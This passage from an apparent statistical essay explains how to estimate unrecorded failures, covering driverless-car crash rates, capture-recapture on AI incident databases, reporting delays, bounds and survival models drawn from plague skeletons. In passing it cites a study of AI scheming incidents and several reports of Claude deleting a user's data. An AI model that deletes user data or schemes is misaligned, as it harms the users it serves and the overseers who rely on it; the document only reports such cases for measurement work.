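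Waymo also pools the miles driven by all its software versions, including those it has replaced. An older snapshot on its website lets readers separate early miles from later ones. In the first 71.1 million miles there were 34 crashes with an airbag deployment, 71% fewer than expected with human drivers. The total by June 2026 was about 80, so the next 200 million miles had about 46, which is about 86% fewer than expected with human drivers. The rate fell from 0.48 to 0.23 per million miles.

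Chance is unlikely to explain such a large drop. A move to easier streets is also an unlikely explanation, because the human benchmark hardly changed. Better software is a plausible reason, although Waymo may also have changed how it classifies crashes. The pooled figure of 82% therefore probably understates how well the recent fleet has performed.

However, it would not reveal a bad new release. Suppose an update doubled the recent rate of airbag crashes and the fleet drove 10 million miles with it (both figures are invented). That would add about two crashes to a total of 80. Waymo says it decides whether new software is ready by relying on tests before each release, not on these statistics.

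Selective survival affects the comparison between companies more than the comparison between versions. Cruise stopped driverless operation in October 2023 and did not publish enough mileage for Teoh and colleagues to calculate its crash rate. Thirty-five percent of its reported crashes were serious enough that a person would or might have told the police, compared with 18% of Waymo's. This difference is a reason not to use the record of Waymo, the surviving company, as an estimate for driverless cars in general, though it doesn't establish that Cruise crashed more often per mile.

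### How many miles without a death?

Waymo does not report deaths separately because it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant result. A formula called the rule of three gives a rough estimate of how many miles it would need.

Suppose deaths occur independently at a constant rate of λ per mile. The chance of having none in n miles is e^(−λn). This chance is 5% when λn = −ln(0.05), which is almost exactly 3. After n miles without a death, the 95% upper bound on the rate is therefore

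3 / n.

At an older US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, a fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that its death rate was no higher. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, gives a newer rate of 1.20, based on 39,345 deaths in 2024. That lowers the requirement to 250 million miles.

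Waymo has driven further than that, but the rule applies only if nobody has died in any crash involving its cars, whoever was at fault. After one death, 4.74 replaces the 3 in the formula and the requirement rises to about 395 million miles. The rule also assumes independence, which may not hold because cars that run the same software can share a fault.

The national rate is a rough benchmark because it includes freeways and country roads. On the streets that Teoh and colleagues studied, about 2.2 human-driven vehicles were in fatal crashes per 100 million miles. A fleet would need only about 136 million miles without a fatal crash to show that its rate is no higher. Waymo had none in the 50 million miles they examined, but this is weak evidence about deaths because it gives an upper bound of 6 per 100 million miles, almost three times the human rate.

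Failing the test is also weak evidence that a fleet is dangerous. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would have only a 5% chance of covering the required distance without a death, and a fleet with half the human death rate would have a 22% chance.

### Crashes that a human driver prevents

Tesla's customers mostly use its automation under supervision, so the crash record describes the car and its driver together. If a car makes 100 dangerous errors and the driver catches 98, the record contains two crashes. Without a driver it might contain 100. In general,

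recorded crashes = dangerous errors × (1 − share caught).

Two crashes could also come from 20 errors if drivers caught 90% of them. The crash records would be identical, but one system would be five times as dangerous without supervision.

Drivers often take over when they expect a crash, so nobody can observe what the car would have done next. This is a form of informative censoring, and it removes from the record the cases most useful for judging unsupervised driving.

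The supervised crash rate may not show whether the software is improving. Suppose an update halves the number of dangerous errors from 100 to 50, but drivers become less attentive and catch 94% of them instead of 98% (invented numbers). Crashes with drivers supervising rise from two to three, even though the software is better.

Teoh and colleagues' data contain a hint of this censoring. Among crashes that a person would or might have reported, the automated car hit the other party in 17 of 105 driverless cases (16%) and in 4 of 53 cases (8%) with a human driver on board. One would expect this difference if drivers prevent many of the crashes their own car would cause but can do less about being hit. The numbers are too small to rule out chance, and the companies also used supervised and driverless cars in different places.

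In San Francisco, automated cars with a safety driver crashed about as often as human drivers, according to *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024). This is weak evidence of how the same cars would have performed without a safety driver.

Simulation can recover some of the crashes that are missing from the record because a driver took over. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) covers 6.1 million miles with trained drivers and includes collisions that happened only in simulation. Counting these collisions is much better than treating every takeover as a success, but the count depends on how accurately the simulation predicts what the car and everyone around it would have done.

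The latest figures for supervised Teslas come from *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* by Motorhead (2026), a critic. Motorhead counted 950 crashes with airbag deployments in federal reports for January to September 2026, about 2.7 times as many as a year earlier, and argues that crashes grew faster than miles driven.

The share of miles driven off highways rose from 36% to 42% over roughly the same period. If those miles were twice as risky as highway miles (an invented ratio), the shift would raise the overall crash rate by only about 4%. Most of the growth in crashes must have other causes, such as more driving or less attentive drivers.

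Road type can distort comparisons between systems. *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data* examined one manufacturer's claim that its more automated cars crashed 43% less often than its less automated ones. Controlling for how much of the driving was on freeways reduced the difference to 10%.

Tesla has far less evidence about unsupervised driving. In July 2026 its head of AI said that its robotaxis had driven more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). Even if that meant no crashes of the kind people report to the police, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 7.9 per million miles, about twice the human rate in Teoh and colleagues' study. Human drivers would have had about 1.5 such crashes on average over the same distance, and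 an equally safe fleet would have had none about a fifth of the time.

Cars with no one at the wheel can also have human help. Motorhead counts five interventions by remote operators in the federal reports on Tesla's robotaxis. Waymo's staff can give its cars information in unusual situations, and the company cites an outside audit that found its cars autonomous by industry standards. Teoh and colleagues want the federal reports to distinguish such advice from direct remote control, because a remote operator who steers a car away from danger keeps a possible crash out of the record, just as a driver on board would.

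## Can the unrecorded failures be estimated?

AI incident records cannot list crashes that a human driver prevented, and most also omit some failures that did happen. Ecologists, insurers and survey statisticians have methods for estimating how much a list leaves out. Each method relies on an assumption, and AI incident records meet some of these assumptions much better than others.

### Comparing two lists

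To estimate how many fish live in a lake, an ecologist can catch some, mark them, release them and later catch a second batch. If the second batch includes 30% of the marked fish, it probably includes about 30% of all the fish. This method is called capture-recapture, and it also works with two lists of failures. If the lists contain n₁ and n₂ failures and share m of them, then

estimated total = n₁ × n₂ / m.

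In an invented example, one list has 400 failures, another has 300, and 120 are on both. The second list includes 120 / 400 = 30% of the failures on the first. If it also includes 30% of all failures, the total is 300 / 0.3 = 1,000. The two lists contain 580 different failures, so about 420 would be on neither.

The calculation assumes that a failure on the first list is no more likely than any other to be on the second. Hidden heterogeneity breaks this assumption. In the next example, also invented, each visible failure has a 0.6 chance of reaching each list and each obscure failure has a 0.05 chance.

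| | Failures | On each list | On both lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible | 500 | 300 | 180 |
| Obscure | 1,500 | 75 | 4 |
| Total | 2,000 | 375 | 184 |

The estimate is 375 × 375 / 184, or about 765, but 2,000 failures happened. The lists contain about 566 different failures, so the method puts the number missing at about 199, when it is actually about 1,434. Nearly all the failures on both lists are visible ones, which makes the lists look far more complete than they are. The second list includes 49% of the failures on the first but only 19% of all failures.

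If each failure has the same chance of reaching either list, the expected estimate is roughly

N / (1 + c²),

where N is the true total and c is the standard deviation of the inclusion probabilities divided by their average. Here c² is 1.61. Halving every inclusion probability would leave c unchanged, so the estimate would still be about 765. The size of the error depends on how unequal the chances are, not on how many failures the lists contain.

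An analyst who could tell visible failures from obscure ones could estimate each group separately and get the right answers, 500 and 1,500. But the estimate for obscure failures depends on about four shared cases. If chance produced two instead, the estimate would be about 2,800, and if it produced six, about 940.

Mengesha and colleagues think that two of the best-known AI incident databases, the AI Incident Database (AIID) and the OECD's monitor, AIM, probably draw on substantially overlapping sources. One news article can therefore put a failure in both. If such articles added 60 shared cases to the example without changing the length of either list, the estimate would fall from 765 to about 577.

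Unequal visibility and shared sources both make the estimate too low, so it could serve as a minimum. However, the estimate also depends on matching the entries correctly. In the first example, an analyst who missed 30 of the 120 matches would get 1,333 failures instead of 1,000, and one who made 30 false matches would get 800.

Both mistakes are easy to make with AI incidents. AIM can split one event into several entries, while software that groups similar reports can merge separate events. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), a study of AI scheming incidents, gives the example of several unrelated cases in which Claude deleted a user's data. The software could link one report to a second, and the second to a third, until it had merged them all into one incident. The researchers therefore checked every group of three or more posts by hand.

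### Has anyone tried this with AI failures?

Literature searches found no capture-recapture estimate based on the AIID or AIM. Mengesha and colleagues cite a 1993 epidemiology paper on the method but do not use it. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) combines 1,200 entries from the AIID, 1,478 from the AIAAIC repository and 7,027 from AIM without removing incidents that appear in more than one database. Allmendinger and colleagues matched incidents across the same three databases, but they did this to remove duplicates, not to estimate the number of incidents missing from all three.

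The estimate depends heavily on the overlap between databases, as the cases of chatbots and self-harm show. For 2025, Mengesha and colleagues found six cases concerning individuals in the AIID and three in AIM, but they do not report how many appeared in both. The estimated total would be 6 if all three AIM cases were also in the AIID, 9 if two were, and 18 if only one was. If none were, the formula would require dividing by zero.

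Statisticians often use a version called Chapman's estimate for small numbers:

(n₁ + 1) × (n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1.

The estimated total is 6 with three shared cases, 8 with two, 13 with one and 27 with none. Even a reliable estimate would cover only the kinds of cases that reach the news, so it would reveal little about the 4 million harmful conversations that Mengesha and colleagues estimated for the same year.

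The closest AI application is *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026), which tested whether the overlap between incomplete logs could show how many of an AI agent's actions were missing from all of them. Logs can lose entries, for example, when a program that forwards them crashes.

In the main experiment, Theodoro replayed recorded agent sessions, shut down the programs that forwarded two of the logs, and restarted them 15 to 45 seconds later. A third record captured the environment's final state. A separate ledger counted every action, so Theodoro could check the estimates against it. Each run had 316 to 353 actions, and on average 6.8% of them were missing from all three records.

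Theodoro combined the two logs into one list and used the final state as the second. The 95% interval included the true total in 269 of 277 runs. Another 23 runs had technical faults, and counting all of them as misses would lower the success rate from 97% to 90%. When Theodoro compared the two logs with each other instead, the interval included the true total in 10 of the 277 runs, and the estimates were about 54 actions too low on average, because the same outage had removed the same actions from both logs.

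The AIID and AIM seem to resemble the two logs, because a failure that no journalist covers is likely to be missing from both databases. Insurance claims or hospital records would be better to compare with either database because they do not depend on news coverage, but they would still have to cover the same kinds of failure.

Theodoro also simulated conditions that break the method. In one test, the logs were a fifth more likely to lose actions that left no trace in the final state. The share of intervals that included the true total fell from about 95% to 19%, but the intervals barely widened, so an analyst would have had no warning. In another test, matching entries by what the action did instead of by an exact identifier lowered the share from 95% to 40% in one of two environments. AI incident databases have no shared identifier, so analysts must match their entries by description.

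One way to be open about this uncertainty is to add a number, w, for the dependence between the lists:

estimated total = failures on at least one list + w × (only on first × only on second / on both).

Here w is an odds ratio, which is 1 if the lists are independent and higher if failures on one list are more likely to be on the other. In half of Theodoro's runs, the value of w that would have given the exact total was between 0.83 and 1.29. In the example with visible and obscure failures, it is 7.2. This value can't be determined from the two lists, and varying w from 1 to 8 gives totals from 765 to about 2,160.

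A third list allows an analyst to estimate the dependence between pairs of lists, but only by assuming that no dependence involves all three at once. Researchers in other fields make such assumptions when the missing cases matter enough. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) uses the pattern of which reporting systems recorded each fatal incident to estimate how many incidents all of them missed. It divides the incidents into groups and estimates deaths as well as incidents. AI researchers would also need to estimate both the number of incidents and their scale, because one AIID entry can cover a single delivery robot and another can cover thousands of banned Discord users.

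### Allowing for late reports

Some failures are missing from a database only because their reports have not arrived yet. Statisticians call this right truncation. A failure from last week can appear in today's data only if someone reported it within a week, while a failure from 2023 has had years to appear. The most recent months therefore show fewer failures, even if failures are as common as ever.

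The correction divides the number of failures recorded so far by the share that would normally have been recorded by now:

estimated count = recorded so far / share normally recorded by this age.

If a month has 30 recorded failures so far and databases usually have 60% of their eventual entries by that point, the estimated eventual total is 30 / 0.6 = 50.

For AI incidents, the delays can be long. Allmendinger and colleagues compared the date the harm began with the date under which a database listed the incident, for incidents where they knew both. The median delay was 117 days. A quarter of the delays were 5 days or less, and another quarter were 485 days or more.

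Suppose that every month, 100 incidents begin that will eventually be recorded. With these delays, a database would now have about 75 of those that began 16 months ago, 50 of those that began four months ago and 25 of those that began last week. A plot of these figures would show a two-thirds fall in incidents, although the number beginning each month had not changed.

The 117-day median is only a rough guide. Allmendinger and colleagues had a starting date for fewer than half of their incidents, and when they knew only the year they used 1 January, which makes some delays look too long. The data also miss long delays for recent incidents. For example, data that end in September 2026 cannot include an August incident with a two-month delay, so all the August incidents in them have short delays. Editors may also add an entry well after its listed date, which would make its delay look too short.

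One way to deal with the missing long delays is to follow each group of failures only for the period the data cover. The next table uses invented numbers and assumes that all reports arrive within two quarters of the quarter in which the failure happened.

| Failures that happened in | Recorded by the end of that quarter | One quarter later | Two quarters later |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 40 | 60 | 80 |
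| Second quarter | 50 | 75 | not yet known |
| Third quarter | 60 | not yet known | not yet known |

At the end of the third quarter, the database has 80, 75 and 60 failures for the first, second and third quarters, but the more recent counts are less complete. The combined count for the first two quarters grew from 90 to 135, a factor of 1.5, as each gained another quarter of reports. The first quarter's count then grew from 60 to 80 in the quarter after that, a factor of 1.33. Applying these factors gives 75 × 1.33 = 100 failures for the second quarter and 60 × 1.5 × 1.33 = 120 for the third. Estimated failures therefore rose by half from the first quarter to the third, although the recorded counts fell.

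Insurers face the same problem when they set aside money for claims. Trout and colleagues explain that these reserves must cover losses that have happened but that nobody has reported yet. An insurer that counted only the claims already received would underestimate what it owed for the latest year.

The correction assumes that reports arrive about as quickly as they used to. Suppose publicity had sped up reporting in the third quarter, so that 75% of the failures reached the database by the end of the quarter instead of 50%. The true total would be 60 / 0.75 = 80, and the estimate of 120 would be 50% too high. A backlog among the AIID's volunteer contributors or editors would make the estimate too low.

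Estimates for the latest period are also sensitive to chance. If only a quarter of a period's reports have normally arrived by the time of the estimate, each one counts as four, so two extra reports raise the estimate by eight.

Abraham and colleagues have corrected AI incident reports for reporting delay, which helps compare recent months with earlier ones. The correction estimates only how many failures will eventually enter the database, so it leaves out those that will never be reported.

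### Giving rare reports more weight

If only one in ten failures of a certain kind reaches a database, each one that does can stand for ten. Inverse-probability weighting applies this idea to every case:

estimated total = 1/p₁ + 1/p₂ + … + 1/pₙ,

where pᵢ is the inclusion probability of recorded case i.

The earlier severity example shows how weighting can remove a bias. Suppose 1,000 failures happen at each severity from 1 to 5, and their inclusion probabilities rise from 0.1 at severity 1 to 0.5 at severity 5.

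| Severity | Recorded | Weight | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 200 | 5 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 300 | 3.33 | 1,000 |
| 4 | 400 | 2.5 | 1,000 |
| 5 | 500 | 2 | 1,000 |

The average severity of the 1,500 recorded failures is 3.67, but weighting them gives the correct average of 3. The method needs accurate inclusion probabilities that account for any differences within each group. If the recorded failures of severity 1 mostly came from large American companies, giving each of them a weight of 10 would also multiply the influence of those companies.

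Estimates become erratic when failures have a very small chance of being recorded. In the earlier example of six filters, a diffuse failure such as a biased credit-scoring model had a 0.126% chance of reaching a database, so each recorded case would have a weight of about 794. If 1,000 such failures happened, the estimate would be right on average, but it would have a 28% chance of being zero because no cases reached the database, and a 36% chance of being 794 because exactly one did. Two recorded cases would give an estimate of 1,587.

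Weighting cannot restore a type of failure that has no chance of being recorded, because there is no case to multiply and the weight would be one divided by zero. Bioarchaeologists have the same problem with people who died before a disease could mark their bones. Giving more weight to skeletons with lesions would not add those people's illnesses to the count.

Neither the AIID nor AIM publishes an inclusion probability for its entries. One could be calculated for the chatbot cases from Mengesha and colleagues' estimate of 4 million harmful conversations, but using it to estimate the total would be circular. The AIID gained 12 chatbot entries in 2025, or about three per million harmful conversations, so each entry would stand for roughly 330,000 conversations. Multiplying the 12 entries by that weight would give the original 4 million again.

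An analyst needs a more complete record to estimate what share of failures the AIID includes. For automated cars, California's collision reports could provide one. If the state had 400 reports of a certain kind of collision and the AIID had 40 of the same collisions (invented numbers), the inclusion probability would be 0.1. That figure would be a poor guide to chatbots, whose failures are less visible than car collisions. It could also go out of date quickly, since Trout and colleagues suspect that the AIID misses a growing share of incidents as AI becomes more familiar.

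### What can be said without guessing

The methods described so far produce a single estimate by assuming something about the missing cases. Partial identification instead finds every answer consistent with the data. The economist Charles Manski developed bounds on these answers for studies with missing data.

Suppose that 20% of failures are recorded and 30% of the recorded ones are severe (both figures are invented). Recorded severe failures then make up 0.2 × 0.3 = 6% of all failures. If none of the unrecorded failures are severe, the share for all failures is 6%. If all of them are, it is 6% + 80% = 86%. In general, if r is the share of failures recorded and s is the severe share of those, the severe share of all failures is between

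r × s and r × s + (1 − r).

The distance between the bounds is 1 − r, the share of failures missing from the database. A larger database reduces this distance only if it includes a larger share of all failures.

Bounds this wide seldom show whether the severe share of all failures is rising. If the severe share of recorded failures rose from 30% to 45% the next year and r stayed at 20%, the bounds for the second year would be 9% and 89%. The true share could have fallen by up to 77 percentage points or risen by up to 83.

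Additional assumptions or data can narrow the range, as this continuation of the example shows.

| What the analyst adds | Severe share of all failures |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 6% to 86% |
| Severe failures are at least as likely to be recorded as others | 6% to 30% |
| They are also no more than three times as likely | 12.5% to 30% |
| A random check of unrecorded failures finds that 10% are severe | about 14% |

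The assumption that severe failures are more likely to be recorded rules out most of the range. This assumption is plausible for car crashes but less so for credit scoring, where a severe and widespread bias may be harder to notice than one absurd decision. The random check gives an estimate of 6% + 0.8 × 10% = 14%, subject to sampling error, and requires no assumption about why failures went unrecorded.

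Even the widest of these ranges assumes that exactly 20% of failures are recorded. If the recorded share, r, could be anywhere from 10% to 20%, the bounds widen to 3% and 93%. For most kinds of AI failure, nobody knows r even that precisely.

Counts are easier to bound from below. The number of distinct failures in a database is a minimum, provided that the allegations are true and duplicates have been removed. A measure of exposure can provide a maximum, because harmful conversations cannot outnumber relevant ones. For chatbots and self-harm in 2025, the range runs from a handful of documented cases to about 12 million. Mengesha and colleagues rule out values below the recorded minimum in their calculations, but they note that this usually makes little difference at current levels of reporting.

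*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* proposes using Manski's bounds to study whether failures cause harm more often when a system is more automated. It notes that databases favour highly visible events and that the bounds widen as the share of unreported incidents grows. The paper leaves calculating bounds from real incidents to future research.

The paper also proposes the E-value, which measures how strong a hidden common cause would have to be to explain away an association. If harm is RR times as likely in one group as in another, then

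E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)).

Suppose harm is three times as common in highly automated deployments as in others (an invented ratio). The E-value is then 3 + √6 ≈ 5.4, which means that a hidden factor, such as an operator's appetite for risk, could explain the whole difference only if it was linked to both high automation and harm by ratios of at least about that size. A high E-value makes such an explanation less plausible but does not rule it out.

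The E-value is poorly suited to unreported incidents. If harms from highly automated deployments were three times as likely to be recorded as other harms, the database would show a threefold difference even if the true rates were equal. That reporting ratio of 3 is well below the 5.4 that a hidden common cause would need to explain the same difference. An analyst who relied on the E-value alone could therefore be too confident in a result based on news reports.

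To get firmer results, the paper calls for more than 500 incidents, including at least 75 from deployments with little automation, and for data on all the deployments from which the incidents came. It also suggests comparing cases just above and just below the risk score at which rules require human review, since these cases should otherwise be similar. This comparison would account for many hidden differences between operators. It could still mislead if reviewers notice failures that would go unseen without them, because the reviewed cases would then have more recorded failures even if fewer occurred.

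### Which methods can AI records support now?

Correcting for delay is the most practical of these methods. It needs little more than the dates when each failure happened and when the database added it, and analysts can check its assumption against older incidents. They should use it, or leave out the latest months, before describing any recent fall in incidents as an improvement.

Bounds rank next because they show the uncertainty that missing cases create, but without an estimate of how many failures go unrecorded, they are often so wide that almost any answer fits. They are most useful for testing other people's claims. If someone claims that severe failures are becoming more common, bounds can show how much that conclusion depends on assumptions about reporting.

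Capture-recapture requires a careful count of the incidents that two databases share. With the AIID and AIM, it could at best give a minimum number of failures higher than the number of entries, and only for failures that could plausibly reach the news. A credible total would require a list from another kind of source.

Inverse-probability weighting is the least practical way to estimate unrecorded failures for most AI systems, because it requires the probability that a given failure gets recorded, and nobody has measured that. Automated cars are the exception. Companies have to report these cars' collisions whether or not a journalist notices, so researchers can measure what the news-based databases leave out.

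## Can survival models recover the hidden differences?

Finding the missing failures would still not show how prone each unit was to fail. Bioarchaeologists cannot infer differences in frailty from death rates alone, so they look for visible signs of frailty, such as lesions, and use survival models to test whether people with those signs died sooner. The same models could be applied to AI deployments, using some other recorded trait instead of lesions.

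### Does a lesion mark a frail person?

The simplest test is a hazard model with the lesion as a covariate, meaning a recorded trait that may raise or lower the hazard rate. Adult death rates rise roughly exponentially with age, so the usual model is

h(t) = αe^(βt) × e^(ρx),

where t is age, α and β set the ordinary death rate, and x is 1 for people with the lesion and 0 for everyone else. People with the lesion have a death rate e^ρ times as high as their peers, so ρ = 0.7 would mean about twice as high. A positive ρ suggests that the lesion marks frailty, and a negative one that it marks resilience.

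The analyst finds the values of α, β and ρ that make the recorded ages at death most probable, then refits the model with ρ fixed at zero to see whether leaving out the covariate worsens the fit by more than chance would explain. DeWitte (2014) used this method in *Mortality Risk and Survival in the Aftermath of the Medieval Black Death*, with the period of burial as the covariate. Her sample contained 464 Londoners buried before the plague of 1347–1351 and 133 buried after it. The later group had a lower risk of death.

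Since a cemetery has no record of the living, the model treats everyone who died after age 30 as the population at risk at 30. Population growth makes this count too low, so DeWitte also compared birth rates between the periods. She estimated these by dividing the number of skeletons over age 30 by the number over age 5, and found no significant difference.

Lesions raise a further problem, because people have to live long enough to develop them. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 children die at age 2, and that half of the 700 survivors develop a harmless lesion at age 5. All 700 then live to 45 on average. (These numbers are invented.) People with the lesion die at 45 on average, and people without it at

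(350 × 45 + 300 × 2) / 650 ≈ 25.

The harmless lesion seems to add 20 years to people's lives. Anderson and DeWitte (2025), in *Known unknowns and the osteological paradox*, found the same false advantage when they simulated 1,000 people who could develop a harmless lesion before age ten. When the lesion instead doubled the risk of death, survival analysis underestimated that risk in early life. Leaving out people who had died at the ages when lesions form made the results accurate. McFadden and Oxenham made a similar correction by repeating their 52 comparisons without anyone who had died before 15.

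AI records could presumably mislead in the same way. If operators can apply for a safety certificate only after six months of use, every certified deployment has already lasted at least six months. Certified deployments will seem to last longer than uncertified ones even if the certificate is worthless.

A multi-state model deals with the delay by letting people change state. Everyone starts without the lesion and can then either develop it or die without it. People who develop it can later die with it. Each of these moves has its own rate. Suppose people with the lesion die at k times the rate of people of the same age without it. Then, at any age,

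odds of the lesion among the dead = k × odds among the living,

where the odds are the number of people with the lesion divided by the number without it. Archaeologists cannot examine the living, but they can estimate k from the way the lesion's frequency changes with age at death. In the next table, people develop the lesion at a rate of 0.01 a year, and those without it die at a rate of 0.02 a year (both invented).

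| Age at death | Share with the lesion if it is harmless (k = 1) | Share if it multiplies the death rate by five (k = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18% | 35% |
| 40 | 33% | 40% |
| 60 | 45% | 41% |

A harmless lesion becomes steadily more common with age, while the prevalence of a dangerous one levels off because people who have it die quickly. *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Stronger?* reports that new bone growth and gum disease become more common with age, and attributes this to longer exposure to harmful conditions.

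However, the estimate of k relies on the assumption that people develop lesions at a constant rate throughout life. A harmless lesion that formed mostly in youth could produce exactly the same right-hand column. The analyst needs outside evidence of when the lesion forms, for instance from living patients.

The analyst's choice of which lesions to group together also matters. The study of medieval Londoners described earlier found that active lesions tend to be associated with early death and healed ones with longer survival. Suppose, with invented numbers, that active lesions raise the death rate by 60%, healed ones lower it by 30%, and a third of lesions are active. The average multiplier on the death rate is (1.6 + 0.7 + 0.7) / 3 = 1, so a single covariate for both would make the lesion look irrelevant. Separate covariates would avoid this. The meaning of a lesion can also vary from place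 to place. McFadden and colleagues cite a study of medieval Irish children in which those with more signs of stress tended to live longer.

Even a well-chosen lesion is imperfect evidence of disease. In *Frailty or resilience?*, Yaussy, Marklein and colleagues (2024) cite clinical research in which 89% of people with malaria-related anaemia had a porous spine, as did 18% of people without it. Suppose 20% of a population had the condition and it tripled their risk of death (both figures are invented). Only 55% of people with porous spines would have the condition, and a porous spine would seem only to double the risk of death. An AI covariate such as "a human reviews the outputs" would have the same weakness if some operators only claim to review them.

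### Did the Black Death kill at random?

In 2008, Sharon DeWitte and James Wood, first author of *The Osteological Paradox*, tested many researchers' assumption that the Black Death killed people regardless of their health. If it did, its cemeteries would contain a representative sample of the living population.

The researchers compared 490 skeletons from East Smithfield, a London cemetery opened in 1348 or 1349 solely for plague victims, with 291 pre-plague skeletons from two Danish towns. DeWitte (2010) explains in *Sex Differentials in Frailty in Medieval England* that they needed an ordinary cemetery to establish that the lesions marked poor health in normal times. Without one, a weak link between lesions and death in London could simply have meant that the lesions were poor evidence of frailty.

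Bower reports in *The Black Death chose its victims selectively* that Danes with certain lower-leg lesions had more than five times the risk of death of their peers. Londoners who had such lesions before the plague were only 50% more likely to die during the epidemic than those without them. The other signs of stress also raised the risk more in Denmark than in London. So the plague selected frail people, but less strongly than ordinary causes of death did.

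The formula for odds shows how much this matters. Suppose, for illustration, that 20% of the living had the leg lesions, or odds of 0.25. If people with lesions are five times as likely to die, the odds among the dead are 1.25, and 56% of the skeletons have lesions. If they are 1.5 times as likely to die, the odds are 0.375, and 27% of the skeletons have lesions. In the second case, the plague cemetery would still exaggerate how common the lesions were, but by 7 percentage points instead of 36.

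Some of the difference could come from comparing London with Denmark, although a University at Albany press release, *Study* (2008), describes the two populations as genetically and culturally similar. Research on a later epidemic supports the result. Wissler (2021, *Engaging the Osteological Paradox*) studied 424 skeletons from a documented American collection and found that healthy people made up a larger share of deaths during the 1918 influenza pandemic than before it, but frail people were more likely to die in both periods.

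Frail people are not always more likely to die in an epidemic. *A Heavy Issue* describes more healthy people in plague pits than researchers had expected, and research on plague in seventeenth-century Italy found a higher risk among people with low frailty scores.

Selection can also vary within one epidemic. Among 299 adults from East Smithfield, DeWitte found that several signs of earlier stress raised the risk of death more for men than for women. She suggests that earlier stress may have weakened men more, or that women's health may have made less difference to whether the plague killed them. Either explanation would produce the same difference in the model's estimates.

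### Famine and the plague of 1361

*Selective mortality during famine and plague events in medieval London* (Godde, DeWitte and colleagues, 2025) compared 2,005 adults who died in famines, 105 who died in a second outbreak of plague in 1361, and 3,295 who died of other causes. The study used a regression model to estimate which traits distinguished the groups.

This design compares people who died of one cause with people who died of another. If both groups came from the same living population, the odds of a lesion in the first group divided by the odds in the second equal k for the first cause divided by k for the second. For the leg lesions above, the ratio for the Black Death compared with ordinary causes would be 1.5 / 5 = 0.3. Plague victims would be less likely to have lesions than other dead people, even though people with lesions were more likely to die of plague than people without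 them. A ratio below 1 therefore doesn't mean that lesions protected people.

Among victims of the 1361 plague, 78% had tooth enamel defects, compared with 50% of people who died of other causes. In the main model, which also accounted for diet, the ratio was 6.6. Taken literally, this means the plague selected people with enamel defects more than six times as strongly as other causes did, which is hard to reconcile with the weaker selection found for the Black Death.

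A difference between generations could explain part of the ratio. The plague victims all died in one outbreak, while the others lived at various times over more than four centuries. If hunger was unusually common when the plague victims were children, they would have more enamel defects even if the plague killed at random. Godde and colleagues adjusted for date, but used only one median date for each cemetery.

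The evidence on famine is weaker. Eye-socket lesions were slightly more common among famine victims, with a ratio of 1.13 in the main model, but this result was significant only at the researchers' 10% threshold, not at the usual 5%. They also list short thighbones among the traits linked to famine deaths, but their estimated ratio of 0.76 means that short thighbones were less common among famine victims. They found no significant link between famine and enamel defects, whereas *Frailty and famine* (2016), which examined burials from one of the same cemeteries, had found one.

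Missing data add to the uncertainty. The main model covers 4,679 skeletons from three cemeteries, but only 382 have chemical measurements of diet. An algorithm estimated the values for the rest. Treating those estimates as measurements makes the results look more precise than they are.

### Shocks that affect every AI deployment

An AI counterpart to an epidemic would be an event that affects every deployment at once, such as an outage at a shared provider or a newly published attack. This comparison is an inference. If fragile deployments are five times as likely as robust ones to fail in normal times but only 1.5 times as likely during the event, the failures during the event will be more representative of the deployments in use. An analyst might then learn more about the mix of deployments from one day of these failures than from a year of ordinary incidents.

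As the plague results show, a shock may still be selective. An outage mainly affects deployments without a backup, and an attack mainly affects those that accept text from strangers. These weaknesses may not be the ones that cause ordinary failures. A shock also samples only the deployments still running that day, so it misses any that operators had already withdrawn.

The shock changes the surviving population too. DeWitte gives two possible reasons for the lower death rates after the Black Death: the plague had killed many frail people, and the survivors and their descendants ate better as wages rose and food prices fell. The later cemetery was in use for almost 200 years. The loss of frail people could keep death rates lower for that long only if the survivors passed on their sturdiness, so better food seems the more likely reason for most of the period.

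A drop in the AI failure rate after an outage could come from repairs or from the loss of fragile deployments. If only the loss caused the drop, the rate would rise again as operators launched new deployments with the original mix of fragile and robust ones.

### Estimating frailty from repeated failures

As explained earlier, many values of v, the variance of frailty, can fit the same curve of failure rates over time. A recorded trait can help to choose between them. Take the monitoring tool described earlier, which halves every deployment's failure rate. If frailty follows a gamma distribution, the observed hazard ratio is

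0.5 × (1 + vH₀) / (1 + 0.5vH₀),

where H₀ is the accumulated hazard of an average deployment without the tool. With v = 0 the ratio stays at 0.5, and with v = 1 it rises to 0.67 by the time H₀ reaches 1. An analyst who knew that the tool's effect on each deployment was constant could therefore estimate v from how quickly the benefit seemed to fade. But if staff gradually stopped reading the tool's alerts, the benefit really would fade, and the estimate of v would be too high.

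Repeated failures of the same unit provide more direct evidence. In an invented example, 100 deployments get equal use for a year and stay in service after each incident. Together they have 200 incidents, an average of two each.

| Incidents in the year | Number of deployments | Expected number if all are equally prone to fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33 | 14 |
| 1 | 22 | 27 |
| 2 | 15 | 27 |
| 3 | 10 | 18 |
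| 4 | 7 | 9 |
| 5 or more | 13 | 5 |

If all deployments had the same rate and their incidents were independent, the counts would follow a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. The variance would be about 2, and with 100 deployments chance would seldom push it above 2.6. Here it is 5.6. When frailty varies, the expected variance is

m + v × m²,

where m is the average count. So v = (5.6 − 2) / 2² = 0.9.

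With gamma frailty, the analyst can also estimate the frailty of each deployment. The estimate for one with n incidents is

(1/v + n) / (1/v + m).

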